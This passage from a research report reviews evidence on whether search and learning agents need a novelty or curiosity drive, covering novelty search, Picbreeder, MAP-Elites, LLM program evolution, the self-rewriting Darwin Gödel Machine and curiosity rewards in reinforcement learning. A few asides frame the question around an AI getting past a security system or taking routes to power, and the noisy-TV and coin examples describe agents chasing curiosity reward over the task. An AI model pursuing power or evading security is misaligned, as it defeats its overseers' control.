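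The last row of the table shows what happened when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that robots could drive off into empty space. Every new spot there counted as novel, but reaching it didn't help the search find a way through the maze. Novelty search failed in 95 of 100 runs, and its small lead over fitness-based search was not statistically significant. So it did well in the closed maze partly because the walls ruled out most useless novelty. An AI doing research or gathering resources would have no such walls, and it could keep doing new but useless things indefinitely.

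Lehman and Stanley also varied how they described a robot's behaviour. Recording its position 200 times along its route, rather than once at the end, made no significant difference. Most cruder descriptions made no significant difference either, but the search took about three times as long when the description recorded only which of 16 squares the robot ended in.

Describing behaviour by fitness alone did much more damage. The search then rewarded an unusual distance from the goal, rather than a short one, and treated all robots at the same distance as alike, even if they were on opposite sides of the maze. A robot on the right track could therefore fail to count as new because another had stopped at the same distance in a dead end. This version solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, still more than the 3 for ordinary fitness-based search (4 elsewhere in the paper). Some of the benefit of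 novelty search thus came from no longer requiring higher scores, but most of it depended on a description of behaviour that distinguished useful detours from dead ends.

### Learning to walk

To check whether novelty search worked outside mazes, Lehman and Stanley tried it on a simulated two-legged robot. The robot had 15 seconds to get as far as it could, and it sensed only whether each foot was touching the ground.

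Nearly all the early robots fall over when they try to walk. Fitness-based search favours the one that falls furthest, but lunging forward is not a good start on learning to walk. Swinging the legs back and forth is more useful, but it scores badly if it makes the robot topple at once. Novelty search rewards a new way of falling, however short the distance. Once it runs out of new ways to fall, it has to find robots that stay up.

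Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from fitness-based search. The record was 13.7 metres for novelty search and 6.8 metres for fitness-based search. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs produced robots that took fewer than four steps. The networks from novelty search were also about a third of the size. Novelty search had a real advantage, but a smaller one than in the hard maze, and its robots were still slow, averaging about 27 centimetres per second.

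Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than aiming at a goal. Nothing in novelty search favors refining a solution once it has been found. In a maze, it would go on breeding robots that stop in slightly different places long after one had reached the exit. They suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and then an ordinary fitness-based search to improve it. A calculating agent would follow much the same order, exploring first and exploiting later.

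### Breeding a skull

Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, provides a different kind of evidence because people did the choosing. Visitors saw 15 images, each drawn by a small neural network, and picked the most appealing as parents of the next 15. They could also publish their results for others to build on. Nobody set an overall target, but users found recognisable butterflies, cars and faces. One well-known image, the Skull, took 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

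In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to produce six of these images on purpose. They used the same kind of network and the same evolutionary algorithm, but a computer chose the parents by how closely each image matched the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with 150 images per generation instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations per run.

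| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Each failed attempt at the Skull used 4.5 million images, while the original lineage used about 1,100. Even the successful copies had networks two to four times as complex as the originals, because the search had matched the target piece by piece.

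The algorithm had already produced every one of these images, so it is hard to blame the algorithm for the failure. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity might have made things worse. The early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so a search using a more accurate measure would have discarded them sooner.

The comparison is still less lopsided than it looks. The users bred thousands of images without being asked for a skull, and the researchers chose the Skull as a target afterwards. Its discovery therefore doesn't show that the users had a good method for reaching a chosen image. Woolley and Stanley accept this, saying that even a human would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch, and that visitors who came to the site with a particular image in mind often found it frustrating. Picbreeder was good at finding something interesting,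 which doesn't help an AI that needs a way past one particular security system, though it might be more help to an AI that would take any of a hundred routes to power.

Later work shows that the failure also depended on the search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to reproduce the Skull, and the result looked identical to the original. Gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks, and it adjusts all the connections at once to reduce the error. They first had to rearrange the evolved network into regular layers, because gradient descent failed on its original structure. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that evolution aimed at these images also does better if it includes quality-diversity.

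The copy's internal structure was much messier than the original's. Changing one connection in the evolved Skull could open the mouth wider or make an eye wink, but in the copy it distorted the picture meaninglessly. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large AI models have the same fault, and that it limits their creativity and their ability to keep learning, but their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Their experiment also gave gradient descent the correct colour of every pixel, and no such answer is available for an unsolved problem.

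### From evolved robots to agents that plan and remember

The maze, walking and original Picbreeder studies are around fifteen years old, and their networks had somewhere between five and a few hundred connections. The main reason for caution, though, is that in the robot experiments the evolutionary algorithm selected for novelty, while the robots themselves had no drive to seek it. A maze robot keeps no record of earlier attempts and has no preference for unfamiliar corners. The successful ones typically drove straight through the maze to the goal, whichever method had produced them. So the results fit Byrnes's view that a drive to explore could help while a system is learning and then disappear, and they don't show that the finished system needs one.

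Planning also makes some deceptive problems easy. Someone who knows the scoring rule for the five-bit trap can read off the answer, and someone with a map of the maze can trace a route that leads away from the goal at first, without needing to enjoy the detour. The evolutionary search had no such map. It was looking for a network that could drive, and nobody can tell from a network's connections which small changes will eventually produce a good driver. Planning helps only as far as the planner can predict what its steps lead to. A chemist can plan a synthesis from known reactions, but not from reactions that nobody has discovered. Deceptive problems therefore remain hard for capable agents at the edge of what they know, where much open-ended research takes place.

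Even in mazes, novelty may be a poor substitute for judgement. Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, had a person guide the maze experiments by watching the robots' behaviour on a screen and picking out promising robots. The person could then run a short burst of novelty search or ordinary optimisation. This was three to four times as fast as novelty search alone, presumably because the person understood mazes well enough to tell a useful detour from a useless one.

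Modern AI models have much of this kind of knowledge, and they still get stuck. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models, mostly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of the human users, and gave the models no target. The models kept returning to the same favourites and often published dozens of slight variations on one form. Across 2,000 sessions, their collections were less varied than the one made by humans.

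Several changes made the images more varied, and none required the models to want novelty. Replacing a quarter of the models' selection steps with random ones increased variety, and the images stayed about as recognisable. Models that could see their previous step published fewer duplicates than models with no memory, but showing them ten steps made the collection less varied again and led to many pictures of soda cans. Giving the models up to a thousand different personalities brought variety close to the human level, but 10 to 20% of the images were then uninterpretable noise. When the researchers asked the models to explain what was new about each image and also showed them the whole session, the collections were no more varied overall than when the models saw a single earlier step.

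*APEX* (2026) describes a similar failure in a toy maze of 25 squares. A language-model agent that wrote reflections on its past attempts improved at first, then kept to one narrow corridor and missed better rewards elsewhere. According to the paper, such agents get stuck because they have no lasting record of which strategies exist and which they haven't tried. The archive in novelty search provides roughly this record, and an agent could keep one purely to reach its goal.

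Producing more novelty also doesn't seem to make a model a better searcher. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) studied evolutionary searches in which language models proposed the new candidates. Models that proposed more novel solutions did not end up with better ones. The models that did well were those that more often improved on the best solution so far. That is not very surprising, since frequent improvements tend to add up to a good final solution, but the result does count against using novelty as a measure of useful exploration.

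## Does escaping dead ends require seeking novelty for its own sake?

Novelty search escapes dead ends by ignoring the goal. Most later methods keep the goal and change the rule for which solutions survive. In *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?*, Boldi and Spector (2023) distinguish two reasons for wanting variety in a search. A designer may want the variety itself, such as a hundred different gaits for one robot, or may have a single hard problem and want variety only because it might help solve it.

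The claim about drives is about solving a single hard problem. If a search can escape dead ends without being rewarded for novelty, then the success of novelty search doesn't show that a competent mind must value novelty for its own sake.

### How MAP-Elites works

Quality-diversity is a family of methods that keep the best solution found of each of many different kinds. The most popular is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It works as follows:

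1. The researcher chooses features that distinguish one kind of solution from another and divides their range into cells. For a walking robot, the features might be the share of time each leg spends on the ground.
2. The program creates some random solutions, scores them and puts each one in the cell that matches its features.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a slightly changed copy of the solution there.
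4. It scores the copy and finds the matching cell. If the cell is empty, the copy goes in. If not, the copy replaces the occupant only if it scores higher.
5. The program returns to step 3.

A solution competes only with others of its own kind, so a poor one can survive until a better one of that kind appears, and it may produce good descendants before then.

The trap problem from the previous section shows why this helps. In the ten-bit version, a search stuck at 0000000000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance of escaping per try. Suppose MAP-Elites has one cell for each number of ones. A string with five ones scores badly, but it competes only with other strings that have five ones, so the search can keep it and build on it. MAP-Elites then gets from 0000000000 to 1111111111 in fewer than 900 tries on average.

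Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, prove a general version, in which the average time grows no faster than n² log n, where n is the number of bits, whenever the score depends only on the number of ones. But they point out that swapping the meaning of 0 and 1 at some positions would invalidate the proof.

For example, suppose the best string is 1010101010, and every other string scores lower the more bits it shares with that one. The trap is the same, but counting ones no longer separates the useful strings from the useless ones. Once the grid has settled, every string in it differs from the best one in at least five places, so each try has only about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

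### What the runtime proof shows

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with a plain evolutionary algorithm that selects solutions only by score. Both make the same kind of random changes and can hold the same number of solutions, but in the plain algorithm each new solution competes with the worst one in the population, whatever its kind.

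One of the two classes of problem is set cover, where the goal is to cover everything on a list at the lowest cost. Suppose ten towns need a radio signal. One large transmitter would reach all ten and cost 2,048. Ten small transmitters would each reach a different town and cost 1 each. The best plan is to build the ten small ones, for a total of 10.

A search that has settled on the large transmitter alone is stuck. Adding a small one raises the cost, and removing the large one leaves towns without a signal, which carries a heavy penalty. The search can improve only by reversing all eleven choices at once, which has about a 1 in 285 billion chance of happening on each try.

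MAP-Elites avoids this if its cells record how many towns a plan reaches. Each cell keeps the cheapest plan for its number of towns, so the one-town cell holds one small transmitter, the two-town cell holds two, and so on. The large transmitter can occupy only the ten-town cell. When the search adds a tenth small transmitter to the nine-town plan, the new plan costs 10 and replaces the large transmitter.

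For any set-cover problem with m items to cover, MAP-Elites finds a solution whose total weight is at most ln m + 1 times the minimum, in an average time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. This is essentially the best guarantee possible in polynomial time, unless P = NP. On some problems, the plain algorithm needs exponential time on average to get below 2^(m+1)/m times the minimum, or about 205 times when m is 10.

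The other class involves choosing a limited number of items with diminishing returns, such as places to put sensors. MAP-Elites reaches at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible value, where γ is 1 if returns always diminish and lower if they sometimes don't. When γ is 1, this is about 63%, again the best guarantee possible in polynomial time. In one example, the plain algorithm needs exponential time on average to get much past half the best possible value.

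These averages are a poor guide to an ordinary run. In the proof, the exponential time comes from a very unlucky start, in which one early solution is the bad one, all the others are worse, and the search copies the bad one exactly until the copies fill the population. In the transmitter example, the chance of this happening is about 2 in 100 billion. A run might get trapped in other ways, but the theorem doesn't give the odds of that.

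The proof works by showing that MAP-Elites can follow the same path as the greedy algorithm, which builds one solution piece by piece and always adds the piece with the most benefit for its cost. In the transmitter example, the small transmitters cost 1 per town and the large one costs about 205 per town, so the greedy algorithm picks the small ones. It has the same guarantee as MAP-Elites without keeping a variety of solutions. These problems are hard for a search that compares only the scores of whole plans, but an agent that can see what each piece contributes can pursue the goal directly.

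### Splitting the goal instead of rewarding variety

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, tried another way of using more detailed information about the goal. They split one score into many and chose parents by lexicase selection. For each parent, this method shuffles the scores and keeps only the candidates that are best on the first. It then keeps the best of those on the next score, and so on until one candidate remains or the scores run out.

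One of their tests was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit all 64 squares exactly once. A tour's total score is the number of squares it visits before breaking a rule. The problem is deceptive because a tour of 63 squares may look nothing like a complete one. Suppose the population contains three tours, and the board has four quarters of 16 squares:

| Tour | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
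|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| B | 16 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 30 |
| C | 3 | 14 | 15 | 2 | 34 |

Selection by total score favours A every time. Lexicase selection picks B if the top left comes first in the shuffle, C if the top right or bottom left does, and A if the bottom right does. B therefore becomes a parent a quarter of the time and C half the time. Lexicase selection picks them for being the best at part of the task, not for being unusual.

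Boldi and colleagues compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites over ten runs per condition, giving both the same number of tries. On the knight's tour, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites when the board was split into 16 or 64 parts. They also tested both methods on a deceptive maze, where they scored a robot's progress towards the goal separately for each part of the maze. Both methods solved the maze, but lexicase selection was faster. It failed only when it had a single undivided score.

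The results were less clear when the aim was to reach as many parts of a maze as possible while using little energy. Boldi and colleagues conclude that quality-diversity methods generally explore better on such tasks, but lexicase selection still did better than MAP-Elites when they scored each of 64 areas of the maze separately. Scoring each time segment of the journey separately could lead to poor exploration.

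This result counts against the idea that a search must reward novelty to get past deception, but ten runs on a chess puzzle and two versions of a maze are not much evidence. MAP-Elites might have done better with other cells, and the researchers had to choose how to split the goal, much as MAP-Elites users have to choose cells. The result also suggests another reading of the 2011 maze experiments, which compared novelty search with a search guided by a single distance score. Boldi and Spector consider such comparisons unfair because adding everything into one number discards information that could have kept the population varied. Some of the failure on the hard maze may have come from that crude score.

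### Variety that leads nowhere

Rewarding variety can also make a search worse. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) tested 15 versions of various search methods, running each version 20 times on each of three mazes. Some versions described a robot by where it stopped, and others by which of four directions it mostly faced during each fifth of its journey, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible patterns. A robot can produce any of those patterns without getting near the exit.

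On the two harder mazes, every method that used only the direction a robot faced made significantly less progress than a plain search for the goal. On the hardest maze, only one of these methods found any solutions, and it found two in 20 runs. Every method that used where the robot stopped, alone or together with direction, did significantly better than the plain search.

A search can produce varied behavior and still get stuck, as happened in the easiest maze. In three runs there, MAP-Elites filled all 1,024 direction cells but scored unusually low, because many of the cells held robots that only drove around inside the main trap.

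Adding more features to the description is one remedy, but the number of cells grows exponentially with each addition. Ten directions instead of five would give about a million cells. The way a program measures difference can also distort its search. For example, two robots on opposite sides of a wall can be close in a straight line but far apart by driving distance. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) shows that such mismatches bias exploration, though a large enough archive can compensate by letting the search backtrack. According to *Agent Spaces* (2021), what novelty search explores and achieves depends on the beliefs of the person who defines behaviour.

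Novelty search has limits even with a good description of behaviour. Qian and colleagues mention a 2019 hypothesis by Doncieux and colleagues that it eventually behaves like picking behaviours uniformly at random. *BR-NS* (2021) describes its archive as converging to a uniform sample of possible behaviours. Picking behaviours at random is still much better than picking neural networks at random. As Woolley and Stanley explain, huge numbers of networks produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to search than networks.

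But uniform sampling helps only if useful behaviours take up a reasonable share of the space. If one behaviour in 10,000 is useful, a search might find it quickly. If the behaviour must also have the right one of 100 possible values for another feature, the share falls to one in a million. This would explain why novelty search did poorly when Lehman and Stanley opened the outer walls of their maze.

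Novelty search can struggle in closed mazes too. In the hardest maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, it succeeded in 48 of 100 runs, while searching directly for the goal never succeeded. Surprise search, which rewards robots for ending up far from where recent trends predicted rather than far from where others had been, succeeded in 67.

### Evolving programs with language models

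Since 2025, several prominent systems have used a language model in place of random mutation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of programs that each encode a possible solution to a problem. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, and a fixed piece of code runs and scores the results.

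Such a population can settle on one approach too early. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system, prevent this with "islands", which are separate populations that evolve independently and occasionally exchange their best programs.

AlphaEvolve's developers have published little about how it stores programs, beyond naming MAP-Elites and islands as inspirations. OpenEvolve's rules are public, and *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes them. Each island has a grid whose cells group programs by features such as their complexity and their difference from other programs. A new program replaces the one in its cell only if it scores higher. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses a similar grid and gives the usual reason for having one, that the search would soon stall if it always built on the best program.

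Ablations test such claims by removing one part of a system to see what it contributed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) replaced its MAP-Elites grid with a simple population, where a new program was accepted if it beat the worst member, much like the plain algorithm in the runtime proof. It concluded that MAP-Elites was "clearly necessary" for surpassing AlphaEvolve's results. Exchanging programs between islands also helped, but too much exchange reduced variety and could make results worse.

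A much larger study found the opposite for OpenEvolve. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 sets of search rules on 12 pairings of four language models with three mathematics problems, using more than 3.1 million model attempts. Their greedy baseline always asked the model to improve the best program so far. They estimated the probability that the best of five runs under other rules would beat the best of five greedy runs on at least seven of the 12 pairings. Rules no better than the baseline would average just under 0.4.

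The full OpenEvolve system, with its grid and islands, had the lowest score, 0.033. The highest, 0.914, went to a search that was greedy 80% of the time and otherwise returned to a random earlier program. Even that score may have been luck, since with so many rules in the test, some were likely to look good by chance. After correction for this, the result was far from significant (p = 0.678). Simply keeping a longer list of the best programs brought no significant gain on any pairing.

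Gupta and colleagues used five runs, which they describe as more than the usual three, and they list *CodeEvolve* among the studies that used three. Their evidence against a general need for grids is therefore stronger than the evidence for such a need. But their models were fairly small, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and each run had only 160 to 1,600 attempts. A grid might be more useful in a longer search. The greedy search also had two advantages that the bit-flipping searches lacked. A language model can rewrite much of a program in one step, which may get it across a gap that small changes can't cross, and five separate runs provide some variety even without a grid.

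The researchers also tried choosing the rules during the search. They started several runs under different rules, checked their scores partway through and dropped the weakest. Every strategy had a budget equal to five full runs:

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Five runs under one randomly chosen set of rules | 82.49% |
| Five greedy runs | 84.35% |
| One run under each of five randomly chosen sets of rules | 84.54% |
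| Start 12 runs, then cut to 5, 2 and 1 | 85.75% |

The gain was small, but it came from abandoning work that was going badly, which is what boredom is supposed to make people do. The program only had to compare scores at set times to do this. The timing also mattered. A tenth of the way through a run, the score was a poor guide to the final result, with correlations between 0 and 0.47, so a system that gave up too readily would often have dropped the wrong runs. By the halfway point, the correlation was above 0.7 on 11 of the 12 pairings.

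### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to AI agents. The system starts with one coding agent, built on a 2024 Anthropic model that stays fixed throughout. The agent reviews its results on programming tasks, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few descendants are the most likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

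After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on the benchmark SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original. On the full version of another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. A search that built only on the best agent so far would not have built on either of them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, and it did worse on both benchmarks. But in that version each new agent was built from the latest working one, even if the last change had been harmful. A greedy search would have built from the best agent so far. The comparison therefore shows that being able to undo mistakes helps, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from variety.

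### Where the preference for variety sits

As in novelty search, the preference for variety in these systems is part of the search procedure, and no individual robot or program is bored. In MAP-Elites, that preference consists of the rule about cells and the random choice of which cell to build on. In OpenEvolve, the rule is in the scaffold, the software around the language model, while the evolving programs only do tasks such as arranging circles in a square. The separation is especially clear in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where agents can rewrite their own code but not the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.

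*Surprise Search* similarly distinguishes its method from artificial curiosity. The method rewards unexpected behaviour through evolutionary selection and keeps no lasting model of the world. A curious agent has such a model, and its rewards can depend on how much each surprise improves it.

If the whole system counts as the agent, then the preference for variety does belong to the agent. Like the upper confidence bound, MAP-Elites keeps exploring even on its last try, so the complete system has a drive by this report's definition. But an AI could use the same system as a tool without sharing that preference, just as a chemist can run MAP-Elites to look for unusual molecules, and stop it when one works, without having any taste for unusual molecules.

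In most of these systems, people supplied the rules, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to let their agents change how the archive operates. An AI working alone would have to notice that it needed more variety and find a way to produce it. Writing the search program would be easy, since Pugh and colleagues say MAP-Elites takes only a few lines of code. Deciding which differences matter would be harder, and boredom probably wouldn't help much with that. It might push an agent to try something different, but many of the robots in those 1,024 cells were still driving around in the trap even though they all differed from one another.

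## Do learning agents need built-in curiosity while they are trained?

In novelty search and MAP-Elites, only the search procedure favours variety, not the robots it produces. In reinforcement learning, a single agent learns to act in ways that bring more reward, so if developers reward it for finding new things, the agent itself learns to look for them. This makes reinforcement learning a better test of Byrnes's view that a curiosity drive helps at the start and can fade later.

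The argument for a curiosity reward starts with tasks where reward is sparse, meaning the agent gets none until it has done many things right. Suppose a game gives its first point after 12 correct moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time. An agent that moves at random will get the point about once in 17 million attempts, and until then it can't tell good moves from bad ones.

The best-known example is Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what a player has to do to get the first reward, a golden key: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb one more ladder. In 2015, DeepMind's learning system DQN, which explored by sometimes acting at random, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

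### Paying an agent to explore

Most curiosity rewards fit one formula, which Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, write as

r = e + βi.

Here e is the reward from the game, i is the curiosity reward and β sets how much curiosity counts. The methods differ in how they calculate i:

- **Novelty counts.** The reward is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in the same situation. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Since a game rarely shows exactly the same screen twice, programs usually estimate how familiar a screen is.
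- **Prediction error.** The agent has a model that predicts what will happen next, and it earns more when the model is wrong. One version is surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened.
- **Learning progress.** The agent earns log p(after) − log p(before), which is how much better its model predicts the event once it has learned from it.

Suppose a door opens whenever the agent pushes it, but the agent's model initially gives this a probability of 0.5. The first opening then has a surprisal of 1 bit. If the model raises the probability to 0.8, the surprisal of the next opening falls to 0.32 bits, so the learning progress is 0.68 bits. The reward soon shrinks toward zero and the agent moves on, so the same formula produces both curiosity and boredom in the functional sense.

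Once the agent's model assigns equal probability to heads and tails, each toss of a fair coin still has a surprisal of 1 bit, but the learning progress is 0. An agent rewarded for surprisal would therefore leave the door and keep tossing the coin.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a maze with a television and let it change the channel. According to *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), the agent learned to switch channels forever instead of moving. The curiosity reward caused repetition without progress, one of the kinds of stalling that curiosity is supposed to prevent. Human boredom seems to depend more on learning progress, since the Princeton students found random numbers more boring than numbers they could learn to predict.

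Randomness in a game can trap an agent that is rewarded for prediction error. Researchers often make Atari games repeat the player's last action at random, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a prediction-error reward kept going back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, while the same learning algorithm without a curiosity reward averaged 2,497.

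That comparison comes from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which also describes a way around the problem. The agent looks at the current screen and predicts what a second neural network, with fixed random connections, will output for it, rather than predicting the future. That output doesn't depend on chance, and the prediction error tends to be high only for unfamiliar screens.

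Random noise can distract even an agent trained with this method. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) gave such an agent a television showing endless static, which still attracted it more than anything else, presumably because every image was new. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) had more success by estimating how much of the prediction error was unavoidable noise and discounting it. In a small grid world, the television hardly affected its agent.

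### What curiosity did for Atari

Curiosity alone can help an agent make progress in many video games. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments without showing them the game's score. One version scored better than random play in 75% of the Atari games, though in a few games the curious agents did worse than random play. The agents also learned to stay alive without being rewarded for it, because dying sent them back to the start, where they could already predict everything. But the researchers suggest that curiosity works partly because designers arrange games so that curious players make progress.

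*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reported quick progress on Montezuma's Revenge with a reward based on novelty counts. Two years later, random network distillation raised the average score to 8,152, above the human average of 4,753. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

It still rarely finished that level, which has four keys, six doors and a final room behind two of the doors. Each key works only once, so the agent has to save two keys by walking past easier doors that would reward it immediately, and curiosity wasn't enough to make it do this. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method can handle short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not exploration that requires coordinated decisions over a long time. They also noticed that once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often jumped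 back and forth over a moving skull.

Montezuma's Revenge also makes curiosity look more useful than it generally is. Ali Taïga and colleagues added several curiosity rewards to the same learning algorithm and trained each version for 200 million frames. The rewards helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best versions scored about 5,000 points. But on five of six hard-exploration games they worked no better than taking occasional random actions, and on easier games they often made performance worse. The test was probably a little unfair to random network distillation, because it left out some techniques the method relied on and used far fewer frames than the almost 2 billion in most of the method's original experiments.

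DeepMind's Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) adjusted the amount of curiosity. It trained 32 strategies together, ranging from very curious to not curious at all, and a controller based on the upper confidence bound chose among them according to the game scores they earned. Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

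On four games, including Gravitar and Beam Rider, a curious strategy worked best early in training and a less curious one worked best later. On a fifth, Hero, high curiosity generally remained best throughout. A related agent had no curiosity reward, but it did have a controller that chose how far ahead to value rewards. It beat the human benchmark on 54 of the 57 games, so curiosity may have mattered for only a few of them.

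The same researchers built a toy example in which curiosity competes with the task. An agent moves around a room of 225 squares that is empty except for a coin, and the episode ends when it picks up the coin. The strategy that earns the most curiosity reward is to avoid the coin and visit every other square.

### Remembering where to explore from

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, thought the main obstacle was something other than a shortage of curiosity. The team, which included Lehman and Stanley, argued that agents forget how to get back to promising places, or get knocked off course by their own exploratory actions on the way there. Their method, Go-Explore, works like this:

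1. The program keeps an archive of the places it has reached, grouping similar screens together, with the best route to each.
2. It picks a place, favouring promising ones, and returns there without exploring on the way.
3. It takes random actions from there, and adds any new places or better routes to the archive.
4. After many rounds, it trains a neural network on the best routes, so that the network can play well even when the game disturbs its actions.

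| Agent | Help with exploring | Average score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Occasional random actions | 0 |
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm | Some randomness in its choices | 2,497 |
| PPO with random network distillation | Curiosity reward | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | Archive and random actions | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, using the agent's position, level and keys | Archive and random actions | 1,731,645 |
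| Average human | – | 4,753 |

These agents had different amounts of training, but a second experiment compared Go-Explore with curiosity more directly. A simulated robot arm got a reward only if it put an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore soon found ways to reach all four shelves. An agent with a count-based curiosity reward, using the same description of places, never found the shelf reward, even with 50 times as much training. It earned curiosity rewards for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably.

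Go-Explore favours novelty in that it adds every new kind of place to its archive, but the final network that plays the game learns from successful routes and has no curiosity reward. The main practical limit is that these experiments returned to earlier places by restoring a saved game, which nobody can do in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that learned to travel back by itself.

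### How an agent without curiosity found diamonds

Minecraft seems to offer a clearer case against curiosity. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, the first system to collect diamonds in the game without human examples or a specially designed series of lessons. *Nature* published the work in April 2025 under the title *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. The agent learns a model of the game and practises on futures that the model predicts. It had no curiosity reward, but it did have other help:

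- It earned 1 point for each of 12 milestones, including the first log, a crafting table, a furnace, an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. Each paid once per episode.
- It earned 0.01 for each heart of health it regained and lost 0.01 for each heart it lost, though the researchers didn't check whether this helped.
- Its training gave a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, and mixed in 1% purely random actions.
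- It could craft an item with a single action, and blocks were easier to break than usual, because an agent that acts partly at random has trouble holding a key down.

The milestones greatly reduce the agent's need for curiosity because they reward it for intermediate steps, chosen by people who already knew how to get a diamond. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* explains that these rewards led Dreamer to choose actions that were more likely to end in a diamond. Even so, Dreamer took about nine days of continuous play to find one, while an expert human takes 20 to 30 minutes. All ten training runs found at least one diamond, but by the end only 0.4% of episodes produced one.

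The milestone rewards weren't enough by themselves, since three other learning algorithms also received them and none found a diamond. Dreamer averaged 9.1 points per episode, and the others averaged between 5.1 and 7.1. A better model of the world therefore seems to make up for some lack of curiosity if rewards arrive often enough. On Montezuma's Revenge, which had no added milestones, DreamerV3 averaged only 1,852 points with 200 million frames, well below the scores achieved with the best curiosity rewards in Ali Taïga and colleagues' comparison.

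Recorded experience can also replace exploration. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes the next version, Dreamer 4, which learned the diamond task from a fixed dataset without practising in the game. Dreamer 4 also followed a list of prompts that specified which step came next.

### What language models inherit, and what training takes away

Language models take this much further, because they are first trained on an enormous record of what people have already found out. This makes rewards less sparse. Suppose a model gets 64 attempts at a hard maths problem during training and is rewarded only for correct final answers. If it starts with a 2% chance of success per attempt, there is a 73% chance that at least one attempt earns the reward, compared with 0.006% if it starts with a one-in-a-million chance.

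Pretraining therefore replaces exploration from scratch on problems that the model can already solve occasionally. It doesn't help much on problems far beyond anything in the text, where the model has the same trouble as DQN looking for the key. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this difficulty and several ways to reduce it. One is to reward novelty, but another is to start with easier problems, which requires no curiosity.

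Reinforcement learning can then destroy the variety that pretraining supplied. Researchers measure this variety by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible output. With natural logarithms, a model that chooses equally between two approaches has an entropy of 0.69. If it picks one of them 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.056. Training rewards whichever approach is working, so the model uses it more often, and training then strengthens it further. An approach that would have been better with practice may disappear before the model gets that practice.

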